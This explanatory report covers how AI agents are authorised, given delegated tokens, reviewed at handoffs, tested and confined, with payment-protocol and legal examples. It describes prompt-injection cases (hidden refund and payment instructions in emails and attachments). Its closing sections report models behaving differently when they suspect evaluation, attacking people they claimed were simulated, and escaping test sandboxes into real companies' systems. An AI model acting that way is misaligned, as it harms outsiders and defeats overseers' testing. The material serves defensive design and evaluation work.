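South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a service to check what a person has authorised an agent to do. They build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol that can, for instance, let a calendar app read a user's itinerary from an airline. Their design has three tokens, which are small signed files:

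- **The user's ID token** identifies the person.
- **The agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token** refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do and until when, and has the user's signature.

A service checks that the three tokens belong together before granting access. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn a plain-language request into formal rules for a person to review, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

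*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of such a token. Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The token names her as the issuer and that agent as the only one that may use it. It expires at the end of the period, and she can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

An orchestrator also needs a way to pass a smaller share of its authority to a subagent. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Working backwards from the code to the key is not practical. Suppose a storage service has a secret key *K*. It creates a token with a random identifier and the signature *s*₀. Each new restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the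 key:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only data blocks 100 to 500")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only")

The orchestrator gives the subagent the identifier, the list of restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. The subagent can add another restriction by computing *s*₃. It cannot remove "read only", because that would require *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. When the subagent presents the token, the service uses *K* to recompute the whole chain and checks that the request meets every restriction, so attenuation no longer depends on any agent behaving well.

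Macaroons prevent authority from growing, but they don't force anyone to reduce it. A careless orchestrator could pass on its token without adding restrictions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests using tokens of this kind for agents and adding "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent may be competent to do a task without being able to judge which other agents are trustworthy enough to help with it.

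A plain macaroon also works for anyone who gets hold of a copy. IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable, which seems to conflict with passing tokens along. The two can be reconciled if the subagent gets a new, narrower token that only it can use. IMDA's other rules make such tokens easier to check:

- Each agent has its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department.
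- Records show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.
- A central system issues and tracks all identities and permissions, so that staff can find unusual ones and remove those no longer needed.
- The organisation records each delegation of authority.

IMDA's rule is that nobody may give an agent more access than they have themselves. An agent working for a junior clerk would therefore have no more authority than the clerk, even if it had worked for the finance director an hour earlier.

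A token can also become outdated. The person who issued it on Monday may lose the right to approve payments on Tuesday. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore checks the agent's authority against the organisation's records at each use. It reserves the amount against the limits on single transactions and on the total, then issues a credential that works only once. The reservation helps prevent agents working in parallel from overspending. Suppose 10,000 dollars remain under a weekly limit and two payment agents check it at the same moment. Each could find enough left to pay 8,000, but together they would exceed the limit by 6,000. If the first agent's payment reserves 8,000 immediately, the second payment fails.

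Companies with detailed access rules may not need to replace them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) presents a method for adding delegation chains and narrower permissions on top of existing policies without rewriting them.

### What attenuation is worth over eight handoffs

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate attenuation with a hypothetical system that handles complaints for an Indian revenue official. An attachment to a complaint contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. After several agents have summarised it, the instruction looks like an ordinary part of the case. One agent then asks that a second agent be given the right to issue the refund. Software checks the request against the first agent's own permissions, which do not include making payments. It therefore grants only the right to update the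 complaint's status, and the refund fails even though nothing in the system recognised the attack.

They also use a simple model to estimate how much such checks help. At each handoff, there is an 8% chance that an agent requests more authority than it should. If all the agents share one broad set of permissions, nothing stops the request. The chance that a task with eight handoffs ends in an out-of-scope action is then:

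1 − (1 − 0.08)⁸ ≈ 48.7%

If attenuation catches 95% of the excessive requests, the risk per handoff falls to 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, and the risk over eight handoffs falls to about 3.16%. Adding a check on the final action that stops 90% of the remaining cases reduces the eight-handoff risk to 0.32%.

| Controls | Tasks with an out-of-scope action | Equivalent risk per handoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared authority** | 48.7% | 8% |
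| **Attenuation at every handoff** | 3.16% | 0.4% |
| **Attenuation and a check on the final action** | 0.32% | About 0.04% |

The last figure is only an equivalent, because the final check happens once and not at every handoff.

Darapaneni and colleagues chose the 8%, 95% and 90% for illustration rather than measuring them. Their simulations of 20,000 tasks for each chain length came within 0.41 percentage points of the formula, but this confirms only the arithmetic. A correct comparison of two permission lists should catch every excessive request, so the remaining 5% must represent handoffs where the check is absent or the lists are wrong. In the model, handoffs fail independently, but an attacker who controls the original input could make several fail together.

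Permissions do not prevent an agent from drifting from its goal, because it can do so without exceeding its authority, for example by closing complaints it has not resolved. In the model, drift affects 34% of tasks after eight handoffs, or about 5% per handoff, and neither control reduces it.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping chains short. With shared authority, cutting the chain from eight handoffs to three would lower the risk of an out-of-scope action from 48.7% to 22.1%. Attenuation at all eight handoffs would lower that risk much more, but shortening the chain also reduces drift, from 34% to about 14% under the same assumptions. A company that has already narrowed its agents' permissions therefore still has good reason to remove unnecessary handoffs.

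### Checking work on the way out and back

Checking permissions does not always show whether the user wanted a task done. The payment subagent in the opening example may have been authorized to pay that supplier. The second model in Anthropic's auto mode therefore also reviews handoffs.

Before a subagent starts, the reviewer compares its task with the user's request and can refuse the handoff. The timing matters because the reviewer still has the user's actual words. In the invoice example, it could detect that the employee had asked why a payment was late but the orchestrator had ordered a payment.

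When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks again by going through everything the subagent did, because the subagent may have read a prompt injection while working. If something looks wrong, the reviewer attaches a warning to the results, but the orchestrator still receives them.

This second check is weaker, since it depends on the orchestrator taking the warning seriously, but passing on the results preserves useful work when the alarm is false. That may be a reasonable compromise for software research, but a company could hold flagged results that might lead to a payment until a person has looked at them. Anthropic's March results did not include separate error rates for the two handoff checks. The outbound check has to make the same kind of judgement as the reviewer, so it probably shares the reviewer's main known weakness of reading a vague request as permission.

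Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a safeguard that relies less on judgement. Every message between agents would carry a label naming the source of its instruction, such as a user or a retrieved document, and the label would remain when an agent summarised the message. In the complaints system, the record of the failed refund would show that the instruction came from retrieved content, so an investigator would not have to trace it through several agents' logs.

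Labels are harder to maintain when a summary mixes several sources. If an agent combines an employee's request with a supplier's email, it may be impossible to tell later which sentence came from which source. The cautious rule is to give the whole summary the label of its least trusted source. The software will then sometimes treat a genuine request as untrusted, but the employee can confirm it.

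### When one agent believes another

Agents can spread false information even if every message is authentic and every action is within scope. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a system in which a small planning fault causes agents to keep handing vague tasks to one another until the system is overloaded. Some parts fail, agents invent outputs to fill the gaps, and later agents accept those outputs as true.

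Tomašev and colleagues explain this with the "zone of indifference", a term from research on human organisations for the instructions people follow without thinking critically about them. They argue that current models generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A slight misunderstanding can therefore pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is doubtful in its context, and to query it or ask a person to verify it. They acknowledge that too many queries would wear out the people answering them. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether agents would question the right requests.

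Neither work measures how often agents accept false messages. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) provides a way to do so. Its method breaks a system's final answer into claims and checks each against the evidence recorded during the task. It then counts the unsupported claims and how many of them influenced later steps. For example, if four of a hypothetical answer's 20 claims had no support and three of those influenced later steps, the unsupported rate would be 20% and the propagation rate 15%. Paduraru and colleagues had not yet reported results.

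Ordinary prompt injection tests are a poor measure of whether an agent will resist a hijacked orchestrator, because an orchestrator's message can appear where a user's request normally would. A model that reliably ignores commands in emails might still obey the same commands from the orchestrator.

A company can rely less on its agents' honesty and accuracy by having them pass each other references instead of facts. If one agent sends a purchase order number, the next can look up the unpaid balance itself. If the first agent sends the balance instead, the next has to trust the figure or check it anyway.

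Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than a record of what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-risk ones. But several copies of one model could easily make the same mistake, particularly if they all read the same misleading summary. For a payment, the warehouse's delivery record is better evidence than three agents agreeing that the goods probably arrived.

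### Trust scores

Some proposals would give agents more freedom as they build a good record. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's verifiable history of reliability, from trust, the level of confidence another party requires for a particular task. An agent with a poor reputation might face constant oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation might work with little intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations use trust scores and lower them after unusual behaviour.

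A single score can be misleading because it depends on which tasks an agent has done. Suppose one agent handles 1,000 routine invoices and gets two wrong, while another handles 100 disputed invoices and gets five wrong. Their success rates are 99.8% and 95%. Choosing by score would send the next dispute to the first agent, which has never handled one. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could deliberately inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work.

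The paper suggests replacing the single score with separate credentials for different kinds of work. It also proposes scoring how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning. This second idea is less convincing because, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, a model's written reasoning does not always match what is happening inside it, so an agent could earn a good score with clear but inaccurate explanations.

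Past performance also says little about rare failures, or about how an agent will behave after its underlying model is updated, even if it keeps its old score. A score from before an attack doesn't show whether someone has since hijacked the agent. The procurement agent in the Five Eyes example might have had an excellent score when it began approving fraudulent payments, and those payments could have raised the score further because they looked normal in the logs.

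Tomašev and colleagues warn that other parties could also manipulate an agent's scores, either by falsely reporting its work as a failure or by creating many fake agents to influence the ratings. A company that registers all its own agents is less exposed to fake agents, but a hijacked agent could still file false reports about the others.

Scores are safest when used to reduce authority. Software could automatically lower an agent's limits when its error rate rises, while only a person could raise them. Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest that a sudden fall in reputation should immediately cancel the agent's active tokens throughout the delegation chain. A false alarm would delay some legitimate work and might cost the invoice company a few late fees, but that is usually a smaller loss than letting a hijacked agent keep making payments.

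### Splitting the invoice agent

The invoice company already has a separate model read each email and fill in a fixed form. It now makes that model a mail agent with its own identity and account. The mail agent can only open the invoice inbox and complete the form. The payment agent can read the forms and purchase orders, and draft and request payments, but it cannot open the inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar division between agents that read, agents that act and agents that coordinate the work.

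The split could create a confused deputy, because the mail agent has no right to make payments but its forms cause the payment agent to make them. Attenuation alone does not solve this. If the payment agent received its authority from the mail agent, it could never pay anyone, because the mail agent has no payment authority to pass on. The payment agent should therefore treat the form only as information, and its right to pay should come from a person.

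In the invented example, the finance manager issues a token each month with these terms:

- **Agent:** the payment agent only, with no right to pass the token on.
- **Task:** pay invoices that match an open purchase order.
- **Limits:** 50,000 dollars per supplier per week, and only to bank accounts already on record.
- **Expiry:** the end of the month, or earlier if the manager revokes it.

For each invoice, the company's software checks the order and delivery record, then issues a narrower token that covers one payment of a set amount and works only once.

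The table compares this arrangement with a single agent that has all seven of the original permissions and no other limits.

| Problem | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden text in an email orders a payment to a new account** | Could make the payment | The mail agent cannot pay, and the form has no space for an account number |
| **Hidden text asks for a competitor's prices** | Could look them up and email them | The mail agent cannot read orders or send email |
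| **An agent reads 4,180 dollars as 41,800** | Could pay the wrong amount | Software rejects the payment if it exceeds the unpaid balance on the order |
| **A supplier bills for goods it never delivered** | Could pay the invoice | The split makes no difference, so the delivery record has to reveal the problem |

The form's design matters as much as the permissions. If the form had a comments box, the mail agent could copy a hidden instruction into it, and the payment agent would then read the attacker's words. The company therefore limits the form to numbers, dates and suppliers chosen from a list.

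The two agents also need separate accounts. If they shared one, a hijacked mail agent could use the payment permissions directly, so the handoff would provide very little protection while adding another chance of error.

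## Dealing with agents run by other organisations

The invoice company controls both of its own agents, but not any agents its suppliers may use. In another invented example, a supplier's agent offers 2% off a 40,000-dollar invoice if the company pays within 24 hours. Accepting would save 800 dollars, but if the agent wasn't authorised to offer a discount, the supplier could later demand that money.

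The company can't inspect how the supplier built its agent, read the agent's instructions or see its logs. No administrator has power over both sides, so if the agent misbehaves, the company can only stop dealing with it and complain to the supplier. The two sides may also want different things. A wrong stock figure from one of the company's own agents is probably a mistake, but the supplier's agent may have instructions to make stock look scarce.

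| What the company needs to know | What it can check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Who stands behind the agent** | A signature made with a key the supplier has published | That nobody has stolen the key |
| **What the agent may commit the supplier to** | A signed list of limits, such as discounts of up to 3% | That the person who signed the list had the right to |
| **Whether the supplier has withdrawn that authority** | The expiry time, or the supplier's answer at the moment of the deal | That nothing changes after the check |
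| **Whether the agent's statements are true** | The company's own records | Most facts about the supplier's stock and costs |

Inside one company, the same software can issue and check a token. Before two companies can use each other's tokens, they have to agree on a format and on whose signatures to accept.

### What the common protocols carry

IMDA names two protocols that agents use to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another.

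An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. If the supplier ran such a server, the company's agent could use it to look up the status of an order. The November 2025 version of MCP supports logins through OAuth 2.1. A server must refuse tokens issued for a different service and must not pass on its callers' tokens, which prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. But MCP can't guarantee that a tool matches its description, so a tool for checking orders could also return a hidden instruction.

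Under A2A, an agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. Other agents can then send the agent tasks and receive the results. Neither side has to reveal its agent's instructions, memory or tools, which protects trade secrets but also prevents the other side from seeing how the agent makes decisions. The owner writes the card, so an entry such as "negotiates discounts" doesn't prove that the agent has authority to give them.

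An OAuth token that allows an agent to place orders would work just as well if the agent misread a request for one printer and ordered ten.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard designed to provide evidence of what a user authorised. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

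The evidence consists of signed files called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, recipient and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be *open*, meaning it sets limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning it authorises one particular purchase. Older descriptions of AP2 refer to intent, cart and payment mandates, but version 0.2 works differently, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' payments.

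One of AP2's examples is a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the user will not be there to approve the purchase, it goes as follows:

1. **The agent drafts the limits.** It repeats the request back to the user and prepares two open mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other sets the price range and the permitted card.
2. **The user signs.** A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model, displays the drafts. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.
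3. **The agent finds the shoes.** When the price falls to, say, $95, it fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the total.
4. **The agent closes the mandates.** It signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this purchase with its own key.
5. **The agent gets a payment token.** It sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them against the user's limits and returns a token.
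6. **The shop takes payment.** It checks the checkout mandates against the cart and the limits. Its payment processor then confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. **Both sides keep receipts.** The shop signs one for the order, and the payment processor signs one for the payment.

A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, links the two closed mandates. Any change to the file produces a different hash. Both mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout. The shop computes the hash from its own copy of the checkout and compares it with the one in the mandates, so an agent can't get approval for shoes and spend the money on a watch. The closed payment mandate contains the hash instead of the list of items, so the wallet doesn't need data on what the user bought.

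Users can set precise limits. In another of AP2's examples, the user allows one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with red shoes and socks passes the check, but a cart with both pairs of shoes or with no socks fails. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks because it treats any agent as a potential attacker. A shop that is unsure whether a cart meets the limits can refuse to continue until the user approves the cart in person.

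Repeated use of an open mandate is harder to control. After presenting one, the agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. But a shop cannot see what the agent has presented elsewhere, so a faulty agent could buy the same shoes from two shops at once. The credential provider is best placed to prevent this if both payment requests reach it. A budget for repeated purchases also works only if someone keeps a running total.

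### Which disputes the signatures settle

The documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol, UCP, which covers the shopping steps around an AP2 payment, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. How much they protect depends on the dispute:

| Dispute | What the signed records show | Do they settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| **The user denies ordering any shoes** | A signature on the limits | Usually |
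| **The agent paid $140 with a limit of $100** | The limit and the amount | Yes, and the credential provider should have refused |
| **The shop charged more than it quoted** | The shop's own signature on the total | Yes |
| **The agent chose red, but the user preferred blue** | That the user allowed both colours | Yes, in the shop's favour |
| **The agent misunderstood the request and drafted the wrong limits** | What the user approved | Only partly, because they don't show what the user first asked for |
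| **The shoes never arrived** | Nothing about delivery | No |

The first row includes "usually" because whether it holds depends on whose key made the signature. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign in place of the user, if the other parties list that company as a trusted provider. The signature then proves only that the provider reported the user's consent. If the user denies giving it, the main evidence against them comes from the company whose agent may have made the mistake. A signature from the user's own key is stronger evidence, though someone else could have used the user's phone.

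AP2 leaves others to decide how disputes are resolved and how long companies must keep the records. It also has no rules yet for one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. The records can therefore help show which step went wrong, but who pays has to be decided outside AP2.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, AP2's rival from OpenAI and Stripe, concentrates on the shopping itself: how an agent reads product information, fills a cart, starts the checkout, passes on payment details and tracks the order. AP2 leaves most of this to a separate protocol such as UCP. When the Agentic Commerce Protocol launched in September 2025, it used a payment token limited to one shop, a maximum amount and a set time. Such a token restricts what a dishonest shop could charge, but it is weaker evidence of what the user asked for than an AP2 mandate, because the user has not signed a list of acceptable purchases.

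According to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, OpenAI used to let people pay inside ChatGPT but moved this year to apps that retailers set up themselves. The article mentions reportedly disappointing sales at Walmart as a possible reason. A retailer with its own app can ask the customer directly, so it may have less need for a protocol that proves an unfamiliar agent's authority.

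### Keeping vendors' agents inside their own systems

A company can also avoid many of these problems by limiting where outside agents may act. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, buys software from many vendors, and some of it comes with built-in agents. By default, MSD restricts each of these agents to its vendor's own system, according to IMDA. An agent inside a personnel system, for example, could update records there but not change the accounts.

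MSD restricts agents this way because each vendor tests its agent within its own product. Perhaps nobody has tested what happens when that agent acts on another company's system, and the protocols for doing so are still immature. Without the restriction, MSD would also have to judge every vendor's security well enough to let its agent act outside that vendor's product.

Confining agents in this way makes them much less useful to a large company, because many tasks involve several systems. Hiring someone might involve personnel records, payroll, building access and a laptop order. An employee or MSD's own software then has to carry information between the systems, which takes time and can introduce errors. The policy could also favour the largest vendors, since a company that wants an agent to handle the whole task has a reason to buy every system from one supplier.

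Confinement does not prevent harm inside the vendor's system, where an agent may have access to all the personnel records. MSD allows exceptions for approved uses, so the policy works best as a starting point. A company can test one connection at a time, beginning with an agent that only reads from the second system.

### Must an agent identify itself?

Website operators face a different form of the same problem when agents visit uninvited. When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which normally names the browser. An agent can identify itself in this string, or it can look like any other browser.

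Amazon's case against Perplexity grew out of a choice about whether an AI agent should identify itself to websites. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would reveal when the assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a federal judge in California issued a temporary ban in March 2026.

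On 4 August, an appeals court overturned the ban. The main question in Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. Perplexity compared this to shopping with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address automatically. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so Perplexity should be responsible for its visits. The court decided that the user accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

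The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the decision against Amazon as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The narrow ruling did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It also left open other legal claims and whether different facts might show that Perplexity controls the assistant more directly. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

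Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There is no final ruling yet on Perplexity's conduct.

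Amazon has a similar dispute with Meta. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

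Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) argues that the August ruling leaves the hacking law weak against any agent a customer chooses to direct. That may overstate the ruling's effect. The column also reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine. If Meta operates that machine, Meta's computers contact Amazon directly, unlike Perplexity's, and a court could reach a different result.

Security is unlikely to be Amazon's only motive. Daily Maverick puts Amazon's advertising sales last year at $68 billion, and an agent that compares products by price and reviews doesn't need to look at advertisements. Amazon also has an agent, Buy for Me, that shops on other retailers' sites, and it enrolled those retailers without asking them. This makes its demand that Meta ask for consent look inconsistent, but the security concerns could still be valid. JPMorgan Chase, which is in a different business,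 also blocks agents where it can if they use customers' shared logins to move money, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

Current practice discourages agents from identifying themselves. Cloudflare protects websites from unwanted traffic, and since 15 September its default settings for new sites have blocked users' agents on pages with advertisements, though site owners can change this. These settings block an agent that identifies itself, but one that resembles an ordinary browser might get through.

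### The case for shared identities, and against them

A shared system for identifying agents could help websites admit the agents they want to accept. Walmart accepts Muse, but its checks that visitors are human have interrupted Muse's shopping sessions. The property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences sometimes stop agents it permits. If agents had identities that websites could verify, these sites could let permitted agents through without admitting every automated visitor. A public register could also name the company responsible for each agent. If someone stole an agent's key, every website could learn of the theft at once from a single entry in the register.

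One objection is privacy, because shops could combine their records and follow an agent's owner from site to site if the agent used the same permanent identifier everywhere. The agent could instead use a different identifier at each shop, and the register would link these to a person only in a dispute. Similarly, an agent using AP2 shows each shop or payment company only those of the user's limits that the company needs to check. The register would still hold a sensitive list of which identifiers belong to whom.

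The objection about power is harder to answer, because identification also makes selective blocking possible. A dominant shop could use verified identities to exclude its competitors' agents and admit its own. Whoever ran the register could also exclude an agent by refusing to list it. Small developers would be at particular risk if registration required an expensive audit, or if shops recognised only a few large providers. If shops accept the user's own signature under AP2, a small developer's agent can prove its authority without its maker being on a list of trusted providers. If shops accept only AP2's provider signatures, a developer left off the list could be kept out of the market.

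A reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves when they log in to an account, spend money or make a commitment, and leave people free to read public pages with any software. This would cover the actions where a shop most needs to know who is responsible. It would not settle when a large shop may refuse a properly identified agent, which is a question for competition law as much as for security.

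Work on standards for agent identity is at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025, and IMDA refers readers to it for more on the problems that agents cause for existing identity systems. In February 2026 NIST opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to agents. Neither paper is a standard that the invoice company could require its supplier's agent to meet.

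To settle the 2% discount, the company's finance manager can ask a known contact at the supplier to confirm in writing which discounts the supplier's agent may give and until when. Ordinary software can then compare each offer with those terms and send any that fall outside them to an employee.

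## Testing the controls, watching the agent and stopping it

A limit protects the invoice company only if the software enforces it everywhere. PocketOS's cloud provider had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but it covered only one of the two ways to request a deletion. Testing the other would have revealed the gap before an agent used it.

### Testing a control without the agent

If a tester asks the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details and the agent declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the agent's permissions would have blocked the change. To find out, the tester has to send the change straight to the accounting software with the agent's own credential, as a hijacked agent might. The table shows four such tests for the invented company.

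| Control | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **No right to change bank details** | Send a change with the agent's credential, through every route the software offers | A refusal each time, and an entry in the log |
| **Approval of the largest payments** | Request payment with no approval, with approval for a smaller amount, with last week's approval, and while the approver is away | No money leaves in any of the four cases |
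| **Archive of deleted records** | Delete a dummy invoice and have someone who did not write the procedure restore it | The record matches the original, and the restore takes no longer than planned |
| **Monthly payment token** | Revoke it after the agent has drafted a payment but before it requests one | The request fails |

The last test often needs to be timed, because a revoked token may keep working for a while. Some services check a token only when a session starts, or reuse the result of an earlier check for a while to save time. If the bank's software kept accepting a revoked token for an hour, an agent that requested one payment a minute could make 60 more requests.

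Testing controls on what an agent may reveal requires questioning the agent, because any leak would be in its answers. IMDA describes a test at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers employees' questions about the business. The consultancy Knovel ran the test with seven user accounts and four areas of data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts could not see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. This comparison can expose a partial leak that looks harmless by itself.

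The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, says a company should release an agent only after it has tested ways to pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down. It recommends a test environment that mirrors the live one but prevents irreversible actions. The copy's permissions may differ from those of the live system, so the company should repeat the simplest refusal tests on the live system, using a dummy supplier.

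### How many clean trials support a claim

A permission check returns the same result for the same request, so testers learn little by repeating a test and much more by trying another route. They do need to repeat tests of an agent, a reviewing model or a tired employee, any of which may respond differently each time.

If an agent's failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

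(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With no failures, 300 trials therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Even one failure weakens the claim considerably:

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0% | About 300 |
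| **1** | 1.6% | About 475 |
| **2** | 2.1% | About 630 |

Showing that an agent's error rate is below 1% may not be good enough. At 1,000 invoices a month, a 1% rate would mean ten wrong payments, twice as many as the hypothetical rate of one error in 200 used so far. An agent with that hypothetical rate would have a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running one invoice 300 times shows only how consistently the agent handles that invoice. Testers can get a misleading result if they correct the agent after a failure, repeat only the failed case and count the other 299 as passes. The corrected agent is a different system, and the correction may have broken something else. The World Economic Forum asks organisations to record which configuration produced each result, so that nobody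 attributes an old model's results to a new one.

### When the model recognises the test

Even well-chosen trials may mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour.

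Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI researchers compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what one might expect from models that know they are being watched. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about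 heeding warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning itself as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions. Still, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so such a test can help a company choose between agents even if it gives the wrong failure rate.

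A permission check works the same way whatever the model believes, which is another reason to test controls separately. When a model misbehaves in a test, its belief that nothing was real is a poor excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

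### Tests that reached real systems

Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated copies of an earlier incident involving real people. AISI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, while it was testing models' hacking abilities on simulated networks, some of the models took unauthorised actions against outsiders. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the developers' safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected. AISI found no resulting harm.

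OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which prompted Anthropic to examine its own past hacking tests. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a miscommunication had left internet access open in 141,006 of them. In three, a model got into a real company's systems. One model realised what had happened and stopped, while the other two continued. Such break-ins occurred in about one run in 47,000, so a few hundred supervised trials would probably not have revealed the problem.

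Thezvi criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for leaving their models unsupervised and for not first testing whether the models could break out. A simple attempt to reach an outside website from the test machine would have revealed Anthropic's open connection, but it would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose model found new ways out. A stronger test would use a capable model to look for ways to escape, but that test would need a second barrier around it.

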